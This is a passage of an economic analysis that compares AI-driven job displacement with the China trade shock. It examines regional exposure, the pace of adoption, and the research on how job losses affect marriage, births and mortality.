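The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, argues that AI will mostly affect people and places that can cope. Its *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026, compares people whose jobs score highly on the 2023 AI exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with the 5% of workers whose industries faced the fastest growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007, about 6 million people. Nobody knows what level of exposure leads to job loss, so the paper uses several cutoffs. The broadest includes everyone with at least half their tasks exposed.

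| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI, broadest group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school diploma or less | About 60% | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten hardest-hit zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

AI-exposed places are better educated than average, whereas the places most exposed to Chinese imports were less educated. Narrower definitions of AI exposure make this contrast larger, along with the contrast in pay. In *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, Ozimek, who co-wrote the analysis, gives two examples of why education matters: Raleigh and San Jose, which were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports and "did just fine".

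Earlier import surges support the argument. Autor and colleagues cite a study of import competition in the 1970s and 1980s from Japan and from Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. It found that the Japanese surge did not affect local employment rates. The zones that competed with imports from these countries had higher incomes and more graduates than the zones that Chinese imports hit later. But another study they cite found that the Japanese surge reduced Black workers' manufacturing employment relative to white workers', so average results can hide worse outcomes for some groups.

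Autor expects AI's effects to be more spread out than those of the China trade shock. Gardels, in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, quotes him as saying that "there is no clerical capital of America". The country has already lost millions of clerical jobs without a local collapse like Hickory's. Autor also expects AI to change jobs within industries rather than wipe out whole industries, and to make many firms more profitable, though he warns that their workers may not benefit.

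### Breadth, speed and lost spending

The ratios of 5.8 and 1.2 measure how concentrated exposure is, not how much of it there is. Multiplying each ratio by the overall share of workers who are highly exposed gives an estimate for the hardest-hit places. About 29% of workers would be highly exposed in the ten zones hit hardest by Chinese imports (5.8 × 5%), and about 32% in the ten zones most exposed to AI (1.2 × 27%). These estimates are rough because the Economic Innovation Group's ratios compare average exposure, not shares of workers. Comparing them also assumes that an AI-exposed job is as much at risk as a factory job that faced Chinese competition, although most AI-exposed jobs may survive. If the risk were equal, the worst-hit places would fare about the same in both cases, but the average place would fare far worse with AI.

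A broad shock also leaves workers with fewer places to go. A laid-off furniture worker could have moved to a city where jobs were growing, even if few did. The Economic Innovation Group counters that a national slump is easier to treat than a local one, because the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates for the whole country but not for Hickory alone. This is a strong argument about lost spending, but lower rates would be less useful if firms met the extra demand with more AI instead of more staff.

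The Economic Innovation Group concedes that AI could arrive faster than imports did, since a company may be able to install an AI agent in far less time than it takes to move a factory abroad. The growth in Chinese imports that the group measures took 16 years. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University, projects that 9.3 million US jobs are at risk within two to five years. The estimate ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending mostly on how quickly firms adopt AI.

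Well-paid workers also support other people's jobs. Moretti (2010), in *Local Multipliers*, estimated that each extra manufacturing job in a US city comes with about 1.6 jobs in local services, and that skilled jobs support more than that. Losing a skilled job may not remove as many local jobs as gaining one adds, because laid-off professionals often have savings and keep spending for a while. Still, a city that lost many software jobs would probably also lose some restaurant and childcare jobs. Digital Planet projects that households in each of 16 metropolitan areas, from Denver to New York, would lose between $10 billion and $70 billion a year. Those figures cover only jobs that AI could take over, so they exclude any resulting losses in businesses such as restaurants. They also exclude new jobs that AI might create, so they are not a forecast of net losses.

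San Jose recovered from Chinese competition with such unusual growth in highly paid work outside manufacturing that Autor and colleagues left it out of their 2025 analysis. Digital Planet projects that San Jose will lose a higher share of its jobs to AI than any other major metropolitan area, with Raleigh and Durham also near the top. The educated workers who helped these cities recover are the ones whose jobs AI could do. Most other areas exposed to Chinese competition regained jobs through hospitals, nursing homes and schools. Digital Planet puts the share of jobs at risk at 3.6% in health care and 8.3% in education, against 18% in the information industry, so health care in particular may be able to absorb new workers.

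Autor's remark does not rule out a separate risk to small places that depend on clerical work. The country has no clerical capital, but an insurance office with 1,000 staff can be the main employer in a county with 10,000 jobs. Closing it would cut employment in that county by 10%, but by only 1% in a commuting zone with 100,000 jobs. Manning and colleagues found that clerical workers with little capacity to adapt make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals, particularly in the Midwest and the Mountain West. Digital Planet's list of smaller places at high risk also includes college towns and state capitals, such as Tallahassee, Olympia, Madison and Ann Arbor.

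### Whether scarce hardware will slow job losses

The Economic Innovation Group gives two main reasons to doubt that AI will displace workers very quickly. Economic policy could help, and replacing millions of people would take a great deal of computing hardware. Data centers take time to build and already face local opposition. The group adds that prices of information-processing equipment have been rising at their fastest pace since 1959.

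Despite these obstacles, capacity has grown rapidly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that existing hardware could do the work of 100,000 office employees. At the same growth rate, capacity would be enough for the work of about 2.1 million after two years and 9.7 million after three. If the starting figure were ten times smaller, reaching these levels would take about a year and a half longer.

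Those totals are too high to use as a forecast, however. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and much of the new capacity will go to other uses, such as research and consumer services. More capable agents may also need more computing for each task. The estimate therefore weakens the hardware argument without refuting it. A chip shortage could plausibly delay large job losses by a few years, but it is a poor reason to expect them to stay small. Even with plenty of hardware, firms would need time to reorganize their work.

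### Maps of AI risk in the United States and Europe

US and European maps show a similar broad pattern, nearly the opposite of the China shock's. Large cities and places with many graduates are the most exposed, and areas that rely on farming, factories or tourism are the least. Digital Planet ranks Washington, DC, and Massachusetts highest by share of jobs at risk, and Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana lowest. The OECD's *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024*, which covers regions in Europe and other member countries, counts a worker as exposed if generative AI could halve the time needed for at least 20% of their tasks. By that definition, 32% of workers in urban regions are exposed, compared with 21% elsewhere, and Stockholm and Prague are among the most exposed regions.

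The maps differ in their details mainly because some show exposure and others show predicted job loss. Digital Planet starts with exposure, then uses records of how people use AI to estimate how many jobs would disappear. Kansas ranks 12 places higher for job loss than its exposure would suggest, and Alaska ranks 13 places lower. To convert automated tasks into lost jobs, Digital Planet assumes that each percentage point of automation removes 0.75% of jobs, a figure that can't be checked against past AI layoffs because there has been no wave of them yet.

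Predicted job loss is also more concentrated than exposure. Digital Planet expects 11.3% of jobs in Washington, DC, to be at risk, compared with about 6% nationally, a ratio of 1.8. The Economic Innovation Group's ratio for exposure is 1.2, but it averages ten commuting zones, while Washington is a single city, so the choice of area explains some of the difference. Still, the reassuring finding that AI's effects will be evenly spread may result partly from mapping only exposure.

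The underlying scores differ too. The Economic Innovation Group uses one set of ratings from 2023. Digital Planet combines three, and its *Methodology* gives the most weight to ratings of tasks and the least to a measure of general advances in AI. Two of the three date from 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. With its cutoff of 20% of tasks, the OECD counts far more people as exposed than it would with a cutoff of 50%.

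Maps divided into larger areas show less local variation. Many of the OECD's regions contain more than a million people, so a town that depends on one call center barely affects its region's average. American commuting zones are often smaller, but the same problem can occur there. A town-level map of Europe would probably show more variation than the published maps do.

Finally, ranking states by the share of jobs at risk gives a very different map from ranking them by the number. Small or highly educated states such as Massachusetts, Virginia and Maryland lead Digital Planet's ranking by share, while California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois lead by number and together account for four in ten of the projected losses. The number shows where to expect the most people asking for help, but the share is a better guide to whether a place can cope, because the damage in Hickory came from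 losing so much of its work at once.

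## Predicting the effects on marriage, births and children

In the parts of the United States that Chinese imports hit hardest, fewer young women married, births fell and more children grew up poor. Men's job losses caused these changes, while marriage became more common where imports hit industries that employed mostly women. A forecast for AI therefore depends on whether men or women lose their jobs, and studies from different countries disagree about the effects of women's job losses.

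### Two theories of jobs and marriage

In 1973 the economist Gary Becker argued that couples gain from marriage partly because spouses earn different amounts, which lets one specialize in paid work and the other in the home. Suppose a husband could earn $50,000 a year and his wife $30,000, and running their home takes one person's full working time. If each does paid work half the time, they earn $40,000 together. If he does all the paid work, they earn $50,000, so specializing gains them $10,000 a year. That gain disappears if his pay falls to $30,000, and rises to $20,000 if hers falls to $10,000 instead.

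The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that as blue-collar jobs disappeared, women in poor Black neighborhoods of American cities met fewer men with steady work who could help support a family, so fewer women married and more raised children alone.

Both theories predict less marriage when only men lose work. If both partners in the example lost $10,000, specializing would still be worth $10,000, so Becker's theory would predict no change, while Wilson's would predict less marriage. If only women lost work, Becker's theory would predict more marriage. Wilson's would predict little change, because as many men would have steady jobs as before.

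### What Chinese imports did to young families

In *When Work Disappears*, Autor and colleagues separated the damage to men's jobs from the damage to women's. They split each commuting zone's import exposure in two:

Men's part = sum over all industries of (men's share of the industry's local jobs × the industry's contribution to the zone's shift-share score)

The women's part uses women's share of the jobs instead, and the two parts add up to the zone's original score. If men held 70% of the jobs in a furniture town that scored 5, the men's part would be 3.5 and the women's part 1.5. A clothing town with the same total might have the reverse. Nationally, men's jobs accounted for 60% of the rise in exposure.

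The study covers 1990 to 2014 and mostly concerns adults aged 18 to 39. The table shows the effect of a one-point rise in import penetration, roughly what the average zone experienced in a decade. The last two columns show the estimated effect if the whole rise had affected only men's jobs or only women's jobs.

| Outcome | Level in 1990 | Overall effect | All on men's jobs | All on women's jobs |
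|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women who are married | 53.1% | −0.95 points | −3.57 | +2.03 |
| Births per 1,000 women a year | 86.9 | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | 24.0% | +0.52 points | +3.28 | −2.62 |
| Children in poverty | 18.0% | +0.61 points | +2.13 | −1.12 |

The overall effect on unmarried mothers and the fall in child poverty when women's jobs disappear are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

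Births fell, but child poverty still rose because marriage declined more than motherhood did. The share of young women who had never married rose by 1.16 points, while the share living with children fell by only 0.66 points. Cohabitation also fell slightly, so it did not offset the decline in marriage. In 1990, 47% of children living with a single parent who had no live-in partner were poor, compared with 9% of those living with married parents.

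Imports eliminated about as many manufacturing jobs among young men as among young women. But men also lost work outside manufacturing, so their overall employment fell more, by about 1.5 percentage points compared with about 0.9 for women. Young women who lost work mostly enrolled in school, while young men ended up neither working nor studying. Some of the men whom local women might have married had left the area or died young.

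These effects are large in the places concerned but explain only part of the national trend. Autor and colleagues calculate that between 1990 and 2014, Chinese imports accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the 16.7-point fall in the share of young women who were married. They attribute 1.6 points of the 4-point rise in child poverty to imports.

The data don't show which theory is right about men, because imports reduced men's earnings both in absolute terms and relative to women's. Marriage rose when women lost work, which fits Becker's theory better.

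### Coal, fracking and robots

Older evidence also links men's job losses to single parenthood. Autor and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Black, McKinnish and Sanders, which found that single-headed households became more common in four states where coal and steel declined. Job gains do not seem to have the opposite effect. Kearney and Wilson (2017) found that regions that gained from the fracking boom of the 2000s had more births but no change in marriage. If that result is general, new jobs for men would not restore a region's marriage rates to their level before the job losses.

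Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, found that the gaps between men's and women's income and labor force participation narrowed in US regions with more robots. Divorce and cohabitation rose in these regions, while marriages fell by too little to distinguish from chance. The overall birth rate did not change, but married couples had fewer children, so births outside marriage must have risen.

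Evidence on individual couples is consistent with this. Compact's *How AI Will Harm Working Class Families*, an opinion article, cites a Harvard study in which a husband's unemployment raised a couple's risk of divorce by 33%, while a wife's did not raise it. Some of that gap may arise because men whose marriages are already failing also struggle at work and are more likely to lose their jobs.

### If AI displaces more women than men

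The American estimates for men's and women's jobs can be combined in any proportion:

Effect on marriage = (men's share of the shock × −3.57) + (women's share × 2.03)

The two terms cancel when men's share is 2.03 ÷ (2.03 + 3.57), or about 36%. The formula predicts less marriage above that share and more below it. The table applies the same formula to births and child poverty, keeping the shock at one point of import penetration.

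| Who loses the jobs | Men's share | Married women | Births per 1,000 women | Children in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as Chinese imports | 60% | −1.3 points | −2.0 | +0.8 points |
| Men and women equally | 50% | −0.8 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Jobs at the ILO's top exposure level in high-income countries | 27% | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Exposed US workers with the least capacity to adapt | 14% | +1.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 |

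The 27% is based on the assumption that men and women hold equal numbers of jobs overall. The 14% comes from Manning and Aguirre's group of 6.1 million workers, most of them clerical.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. For the mix of jobs that Chinese imports hit, the formula gives a 1.3-point fall in marriage, compared with a direct estimate of 0.95, so it is only approximate even for the shock it came from. Shifting both marriage coefficients by one standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, moves the 36% threshold to between 26% and 47%. The table still suggests that the prediction depends on how far AI job losses spread beyond clerical work. If programmers, analysts and lawyers lose jobs along with secretaries, men's share of the losses could easily pass 36%.

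There are also reasons to doubt that the coefficients apply to AI at all:

- Imports usually hit men's and women's jobs in the same places. The correlation between the two parts of the score was 0.80, so few zones lost mostly women's jobs, and the bottom row of the table lies well outside most of the data.
- The estimates for marriage cover women aged 18 to 39. Many exposed clerks are older, and a 58-year-old secretary who loses her job will not have a baby as a result.
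- Becker's gain appears only if the husband keeps his job. Imports could close a clothing factory and leave a local builder's job alone, but AI could displace an accountant and her husband, a financial analyst. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that dating apps already seem to pair people with similar educations, and that better algorithms could increase this sorting.
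- Women's pay now matters more to household budgets than it did in 1990, so fewer couples may gain when the wife earns less.
- Young women who lost factory work could go back to school. That is a less promising escape if AI is also reducing the demand for new graduates.

### Danish women who lost textile work

Researchers can study what happens when women lose work more closely in Denmark, because its population registers track individual workers. In *Globalization, Gender, and the Family*, Keller and Utar (2018) studied the removal of European quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. They compared about 4,700 people who worked in 1999 for Danish firms making the goods covered by those quotas with about 5,300 who worked for other textile firms.

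In the years after 2001, men and women both earned less from their original employer, by about 15% of their previous annual pay. Men then recovered, and their total earnings over the following years were not significantly lower than those of similar men at the other firms. Women's annual earnings were 6% to 10% lower in most years.

The women who fell behind were mostly young enough to have children. Among workers over 39 in 1999, who were mostly past having children, imports opened no significant earnings gap between men and women. Single women in the affected firms became more likely to marry and have a baby, and married women became less likely to divorce. The effect on births was largest for women who were about 40 when the quotas ended. Keller and Utar attribute this to the biological clock, since retraining takes years and a woman of 40 who wants a child cannot wait until she has finished.

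In the two studies, imports raised marriage in Denmark and lowered it in the United States, but job losses raised women's marriage rates in both countries. The overall difference probably has more to do with men and public benefits. Danish benefits made up for the lost earnings, so workers' total incomes did not fall significantly. A laid-off American woman would have had less public support if she wanted to have a child.

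Keller and Utar also repeated the analysis for the whole Danish private sector, which let them compare occupations. When Chinese imports hit their industries, women in professional and top-ranked jobs had more children, as did machine operators. Office clerks showed no clear response, and women in service jobs had fewer children. These results don't fit well with the bottom row of the table above, which predicts more births when clerks lose their jobs. If the Danish results carry over to AI, any rise in births is more likely to come from displaced professionals in their late thirties.

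### Education and delayed families

In Sweden, the effects of robots on families depended more on education than on sex. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) linked population registers for 1994 to 2017 to the number of robots in each industry. The table shows how much the chance of each event at any given age changed for employed people whose industry was one standard deviation more exposed to robots.

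| Group | First child | First marriage | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with secondary school or less | −6% | −2% | +6% |
| Men with a degree | +5% | +3% | −12% |
| Women with secondary school or less | +1% | +2% | +5% |
| Women with a degree | +3% | +3% | −14% |

The effects were larger for people who were out of work and whose last industry used many robots. One standard deviation more robot exposure in that industry lowered the chance of a first child by 10% for women and 9% for men. When Matysiak and colleagues used robot adoption in Finland as an instrument, to exclude causes specific to Sweden, the reductions were 12% for women and 17% for men. Men in this group were also less likely to marry, while women's chances of marrying hardly changed.

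The Swedish results for women contradict the American and Danish ones. Swedish women who were out of work after leaving a robotized industry were no more likely to marry and had fewer children. They may differ from the Danish textile workers, many of whom found other jobs. The registers also did not record cohabitation before 2011, so the study could have missed couples who moved in together without marrying. The average effects were small, and Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots contributed little to the fall in Sweden's birth rate.

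Robots helped graduates by raising demand for people who program machines and supervise production, but AI can do much of the work that graduates do. If graduates lose out to AI, the harm would reach the Swedish group whose marriages became more stable as robots spread. Matysiak and colleagues expect generative AI to delay family formation substantially, because it reduces openings for new workers and a bad start in work tends to delay marriage and parenthood. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues supports the claim about fewer openings, since the gap it found is among people aged 22 to 25.

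AI seems more likely to delay births at first than to increase marriage, because delay does not depend on one partner keeping a good job while the other loses one. Delay may also lead to fewer children in the end. Costanzo (2025), in *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, found that robots led to later births in European regions with mostly medium-skilled workers and earlier births in low- and high-skilled regions. In his model, changes in the timing of births went together with changes in the share of people who never have children.

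Other forecasts of falling birth rates are less well supported. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, by the pronatalist writer Daniel Hess, argues that births could fall if AI hurts men more than women, as the decline of manufacturing did, but in most countries women's jobs are more exposed to AI. Adserà argues more cautiously that women face more risk from AI but may also gain more from it, for example in care and education, so the effect on births could go either way.

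### Why a rise in marriage would not rule out harm

If AI displaced mostly women and marriage rose, Becker's theory would not support the conclusion that families had fared well. When the woman's pay in the example falls from $30,000 to $10,000, marriage becomes more attractive mainly because living alone has become harder. The couple's income when he does all the paid work is still $50,000, and she has lost $20,000 a year of earning power. Divorce can fall for the same reason, since some wives will stay in unhappy marriages they can no longer afford to leave.

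Among Danish workers young enough to have children, the affected women's earnings from 2002 to 2009 fell behind the affected men's by an average of 16% of their previous annual pay. Many of these women may have been glad to have a child, and benefits protected their incomes. But a woman who spends those years out of work loses experience and has less to fall back on if her marriage ends.

Extra time with children is equally hard to interpret. In *Automation, import competition, and intra-household labor supply*, Costanzo (2025) found that where robots and imports had raised women's wages relative to men's, women did less paid work and spent more time on leisure and childcare, while men worked longer hours. This pattern fits a norm against wives earning more than their husbands. *Industrial Automation and Intra Household Labor Supply*, another version of the paper, estimates that the norm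 leaves couples worse off because it draws wives out of work they are good at.

Forecasters should therefore track women's own earnings and the incomes of mothers living without a partner, as well as marriage and birth rates. In the American data, marriage rose after women lost jobs, but the estimated fall in child poverty was too uncertain to show that children benefited.

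## Predicting the effects on health and deaths

Losing a long-held job can shorten a worker's life. In Pennsylvania, men who lost them between 1980 and 1986 still had higher death rates twenty years later. Places that lost factories to Mexican competition also had more deaths than similar places. Yet death rates fell in the areas where the Great Recession cut employment most, so a forecaster can't predict deaths by multiplying AI job losses by a fixed rate. The effect depends on which jobs disappear and, for overdoses, on how dangerous the drug supply is at the time.

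### Deaths of despair

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since 1999. Other rich countries had no similar increase in that age group. Much of the rise came from what they later called deaths of despair. Case and Deaton (2018), in *Deaths of despair redux*, define these as deaths from suicide, alcohol-related liver disease and drug overdose, and say they chose the name as a label, not an explanation.

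Case and Deaton tentatively attribute these deaths to a long deterioration in the lives of Americans without a college degree who reached adulthood after 1970. Pay for this group declined, as did labor force participation, marriage, union membership and religious life. They reject a purely economic explanation, partly because the deaths rose steadily through the Great Recession and did not follow changes in income.

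Deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide have since fallen from their peak, mostly because fewer people have died of overdoses. Warren and Battle (2026), in *Pain in the Nation*, put the combined rate at 24.1 per 100,000 people in 2001, 60.9 in 2021 and 48.6 in 2024. In 2024 alone, the overdose rate fell 26%, while the alcohol and suicide rates fell only 4% and 3%. Overdose deaths have kept falling. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, reports a drop from 112,418 a year at the August 2023 peak to 66,937 in the year to April 2026, or about 40%.

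The white, middle-aged victims described in the original research are no longer typical. Panchal (2026), in *3 Things to Know About Substance Use and Suicide Mortality*, found that between 2018 and 2024 the combined death rate from substance use and suicide rose 43% among Black Americans and 30% among Hispanic Americans, but only 2% among white Americans. The rate was highest among American Indian and Alaska Native people, at 130.1 per 100,000. Men still die of these causes almost three times as often as women (70.6 versus 25.4 per 100,000).

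### Deaths after layoffs and factory closures

The best evidence on individual workers comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009). Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania earnings records, like those Jacobson and colleagues used for their earnings estimates, to Social Security death records for 1980 to 2006. In the year after losing their jobs, men who had been with their employer for many years died at rates 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later their yearly risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher.

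If 4 in every 1,000 men of a certain age would normally die in a year, 6 to 8 in every 1,000 would die in the year after a layoff. Twenty years later, when the normal figure might be 20, the figure for the laid-off men would be 22 or 23. *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (2006), an earlier version of the study, estimated that a worker displaced at 40 would lose about a year and a half of life if the higher risk lasted.

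Poor health can cause job loss and low pay, which would make layoffs look more dangerous than they are. Sullivan and von Wachter partly address this problem. They found that workers who lost more pay had larger increases in mortality, even when they predicted each worker's loss from the pay premiums of the industry and firm he had left. A worker's own illness would not affect that prediction.

Studies that compare places also find increases in deaths. Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) compared counties near car assembly plants that closed with counties near plants that stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid overdose deaths among adults aged 18 to 65 were higher by 8.6 per 100,000 (about 85%) in the counties near closed plants. O'Brien and colleagues (2022) estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45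 to 54, and about four more per 100,000 women of the same age. In that study, the increases were smaller in states with more generous public benefits.

Autor and colleagues found that each one-point rise in Chinese import penetration raised men's deaths relative to women's by 64.4 per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 39 over a decade, widening the average gap of 936 by about 7%. Drug and alcohol poisoning accounted for 30% of the increase, and HIV/AIDS, which often spreads through injected drugs, for about a third. Homicide accounted for a fifth, though this estimate is less certain. The effect on suicide was not statistically significant.

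The 64.4 is a gap between men and women, so it would not reflect any increase that affected both equally. This may partly explain why Pierce and Schott reached a different result on suicide. They studied a change in US trade policy in 2000 that removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on Chinese goods. Suicides and accidental poisonings rose more in counties whose industries the change exposed to competition, especially among middle-aged white people. Their study also included older adults, who are not in the figures for ages 20 to 39.

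### Drug supply and economic decline

Layoffs can cause deaths without explaining much of the national rise in overdoses. Ruhm (2018), in *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic*, compared changes in drug deaths across US counties from 1999 to 2015 with changes in five economic measures covering jobs, household wealth and exposure to trade. Drug deaths rose more in counties in economic decline. But accounting for other differences between counties, such as residents' age, education and race, reduced the estimated effect by three-quarters or more. The remaining effect explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths, and possibly none.

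Annual overdose deaths rose from 16,849 in 1999 to 63,632 in 2016. If economic decline explained a tenth of the increase, it would account for about 4,700 of the 46,800 additional deaths in 2016.

Ruhm argues that the availability and price of drugs mattered more than economic decline. In the first decade of the century, most of the growth in deaths involved prescription painkillers. After about 2010 it came mainly from heroin and then fentanyl, an opioid so strong that small errors in dose can kill, and the deaths shifted toward men and younger adults. A slow economic decline does not easily explain why the victims changed when the drugs did. In 2014, New Hampshire and Massachusetts had some of the highest opioid death rates despite healthy economies.

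Case and Deaton reply that Ruhm rejects a theory they never held, since they too found no link between these deaths and economic conditions after 1999. They also object to how he counted the deaths. He classified suicides by drug overdose as drug deaths and left out unspecified cirrhosis, the largest category of liver deaths, which is closely linked to alcoholism. Drug supply does not obviously explain the rise in suicide and liver deaths. Among white people aged 25 to 64, suicide rose in every state between 1999 and 2015, and deaths from alcoholic liver disease and cirrhosis rose in all but two.

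The recent decline gives each side some support, depending on the cause of death. Working-class life would have had to improve very fast to explain a 40% fall in overdoses in under three years. Dasgupta examines three more plausible causes: changes in the drug supply, changes in how people use drugs, and interventions such as wider distribution of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Nobody has established how much each contributed. But suicide and alcohol deaths have barely fallen, as we would expect from Case and Deaton's account if the underlying problems remain.

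Ruhm (2024), in *"Despair" and Death in the United States*, used mental health to measure despair and found that it worsened between 1993 and 2019 in every group he examined. This raised death rates but was not the main reason they rose. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Are Deaths of Despair Really Caused by Despair*, he attributes 16% to 29% of the increase in working-age white mortality to worse mental health, but only 9% to 15% for those who never attended college, the group that Case and Deaton thought most at risk. He also found that heart disease, lung disease and homicide are more closely associated with poor mental health than suicide is. A forecast that counts only deaths of despair could therefore miss many of the deaths that distress causes.

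### Why deaths fall in recessions but rise when factories close

Many studies find that death rates fall in recessions, which seems to contradict the evidence from factory closures. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. The paper begins with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed tariffs on Mexican goods from 1994. It scores each commuting zone by how many of its jobs were in industries that high tariffs had protected and in which Mexico was a strong exporter.

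Before 1994, death rates followed parallel trends in more and less exposed zones. They then rose gradually in the exposed zones as employment fell. Over the next 15 years, exposure raised death rates in the most exposed quarter of zones by 1.9% relative to the least exposed quarter. For men who were 25 to 44 in 1994, the increase was 8.9%. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *The Silk Road of Ashes*, independently found that NAFTA raised deaths among people aged 25 to 55 by 2.1% in exposed areas.

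People over 65 accounted for about half of NAFTA's extra deaths, although few of them could have lost a job. Most of these deaths were among women, particularly widows. Finkelstein and colleagues propose that adult children who lost work could no longer help their parents financially, though their evidence is only suggestive. Deaths of despair also increased but were a small share of the extra deaths, because deaths from nearly every major cause rose.

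They then compared NAFTA with other causes of job loss. The table shows the change in the death rate for each one-percentage-point fall in the share of adults with jobs.

| Cause of the job losses | Share of lost jobs in manufacturing | Change in the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| NAFTA | Over 80% | +1.44% |
| Chinese imports | Over 90% | +1.54% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| Local changes in employment, 1986–2008 | 33% | −0.35% |

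Trade destroyed factory jobs, while the recession mostly destroyed other kinds. To test whether this explained the difference, Finkelstein and colleagues separated each zone's recession losses into manufacturing and other jobs. A one-point fall in manufacturing employment raised deaths by 1.4%, and a one-point fall in other employment reduced them by 1.1%. They could predict the effects of NAFTA and Chinese imports fairly accurately using only the recession data, which is good support for this explanation.

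It is less clear why the type of job matters. Finkelstein and colleagues think that factory jobs may be harder to replace, because they have tended to pay well, last long and come with a union. This fits the Pennsylvania finding that men who lost more pay faced a greater risk of death. Factories also employ many men of prime working age, who are especially vulnerable after a layoff, but this does not seem to explain the difference. The loss of factory jobs went with more deaths when other groups held them too, and the loss of other jobs went with fewer deaths even when prime-age men held them.

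The fall in deaths during recessions also doesn't mean that unemployment is healthy. Deaths fell by a similar percentage at every age, so most of the lives saved were those of elderly people, who die in much greater numbers and mostly hadn't lost jobs. One reason for the fall may be that the air is cleaner when production slows. Deaths from some causes rise in downturns. *Macroeconomic Conditions and Opioid Abuse* (Hollingsworth, Ruhm and Simon, 2017) found that a one-percentage-point rise in a county's unemployment rate increased its opioid death rate by 3.6%.

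### Displaced office workers

The two recession estimates can be combined into a rough formula for any local job loss:

Change in deaths for each point of lost employment = (manufacturing share × 1.4%) − (other share × 1.1%)

The two parts cancel when manufacturing accounts for about 44% of the lost jobs. The work exposed to AI so far is mainly office work, so the formula predicts that deaths will fall by around 1% for each percentage point of employment lost. This is a poor forecast for the people who lose the jobs. The formula describes everyone in an area during a recession, after which many employers rehired, whereas AI might eliminate an occupation's jobs for good. Office layoffs also have little effect on local air quality.

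If factory closures are deadly because the pay loss is large and permanent, the office workers most at risk are probably those who would lose the most pay. A financial analyst whose pay depends on knowing one bank's systems could resemble a steelworker more than a waiter does. A medical secretary may lose fewer dollars because she earns less, but she is also likely to have few savings and few similar jobs to move to. The reassuring results for non-manufacturing jobs may not apply to either of them, because many of the workers studied had shop, restaurant or construction jobs.

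Because women die at lower rates than men, job loss would cause fewer extra deaths among them even if it raised their risk by the same percentage. A 10% increase in deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide would mean about seven more deaths a year per 100,000 men and two to three more per 100,000 women. Evidence from Chinese imports is consistent with this. A one-point shock falling entirely on men's jobs widened the mortality gap between young men and women by 189.7 deaths per 100,000 over a decade. One falling entirely on women's jobs narrowed it by 77.1, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. A narrower gap could mean fewer deaths among men or more among women, so it does not show that women were unharmed.

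Education should also protect many exposed workers. Schwartz and Gonzalez Velastin (2025) found in *The Gender Gap in Life Expectancy in the United States* that drug deaths account for almost all the growth in women's life expectancy advantage since 2012, and that they widened the gap much more among people without a college degree. Clerical workers without degrees therefore have less of this protection. Graduates start from a lower risk, but most evidence on job loss and death comes from blue-collar men, so nobody knows how much permanently losing professional work would raise graduates' risk.

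Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 of the 610,000 displaced workers in the earlier illustration, most of them clerical, would die in a normal year, or about 1,800 people. If the Pennsylvania figures applied, another 900 to 1,800 would die in the first year after the layoffs, with smaller proportional increases for years afterward. This estimate is probably too high, because the Pennsylvania figures come from men with long service, while the displaced group is mostly female and includes many people with shorter service. Deaths on this scale would hardly show in national statistics, so researchers would need to match employment records to death records to find them.

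### Local drug supply

Forecasts of overdose deaths should start from the current drug supply in each place, because job loss is more dangerous where drugs are deadlier. Overdose deaths have fallen nationally, but the trend varies widely by place. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, found that between the years ending in March 2025 and March 2026, deaths fell in 842 counties and rose in 430. Nearly half of all counties could not be compared because privacy rules hide small counts. Deaths have been rising in Arizona, possibly because dealers there switched from counterfeit pills to powdered fentanyl later than dealers elsewhere.

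Some places with many exposed jobs also have high overdose rates. Digital Planet ranks Maryland among the states with the highest share of jobs at risk from AI, and Baltimore has 82 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 residents, about four times the national rate. Most people who lose office jobs in the Baltimore area will never use fentanyl, but if they spend less, the cooks and cleaners who lose work as a result may live in neighborhoods where it is common. Much of Appalachia has relatively few of the office jobs most exposed to AI, but The Daily Yonder's *"Deaths of Despair" Decline Nationwide, but Still More Prevalent in Appalachia* (2026) reports that the region's rate is 33% higher than the rest of the country's.

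### Young people who are never hired

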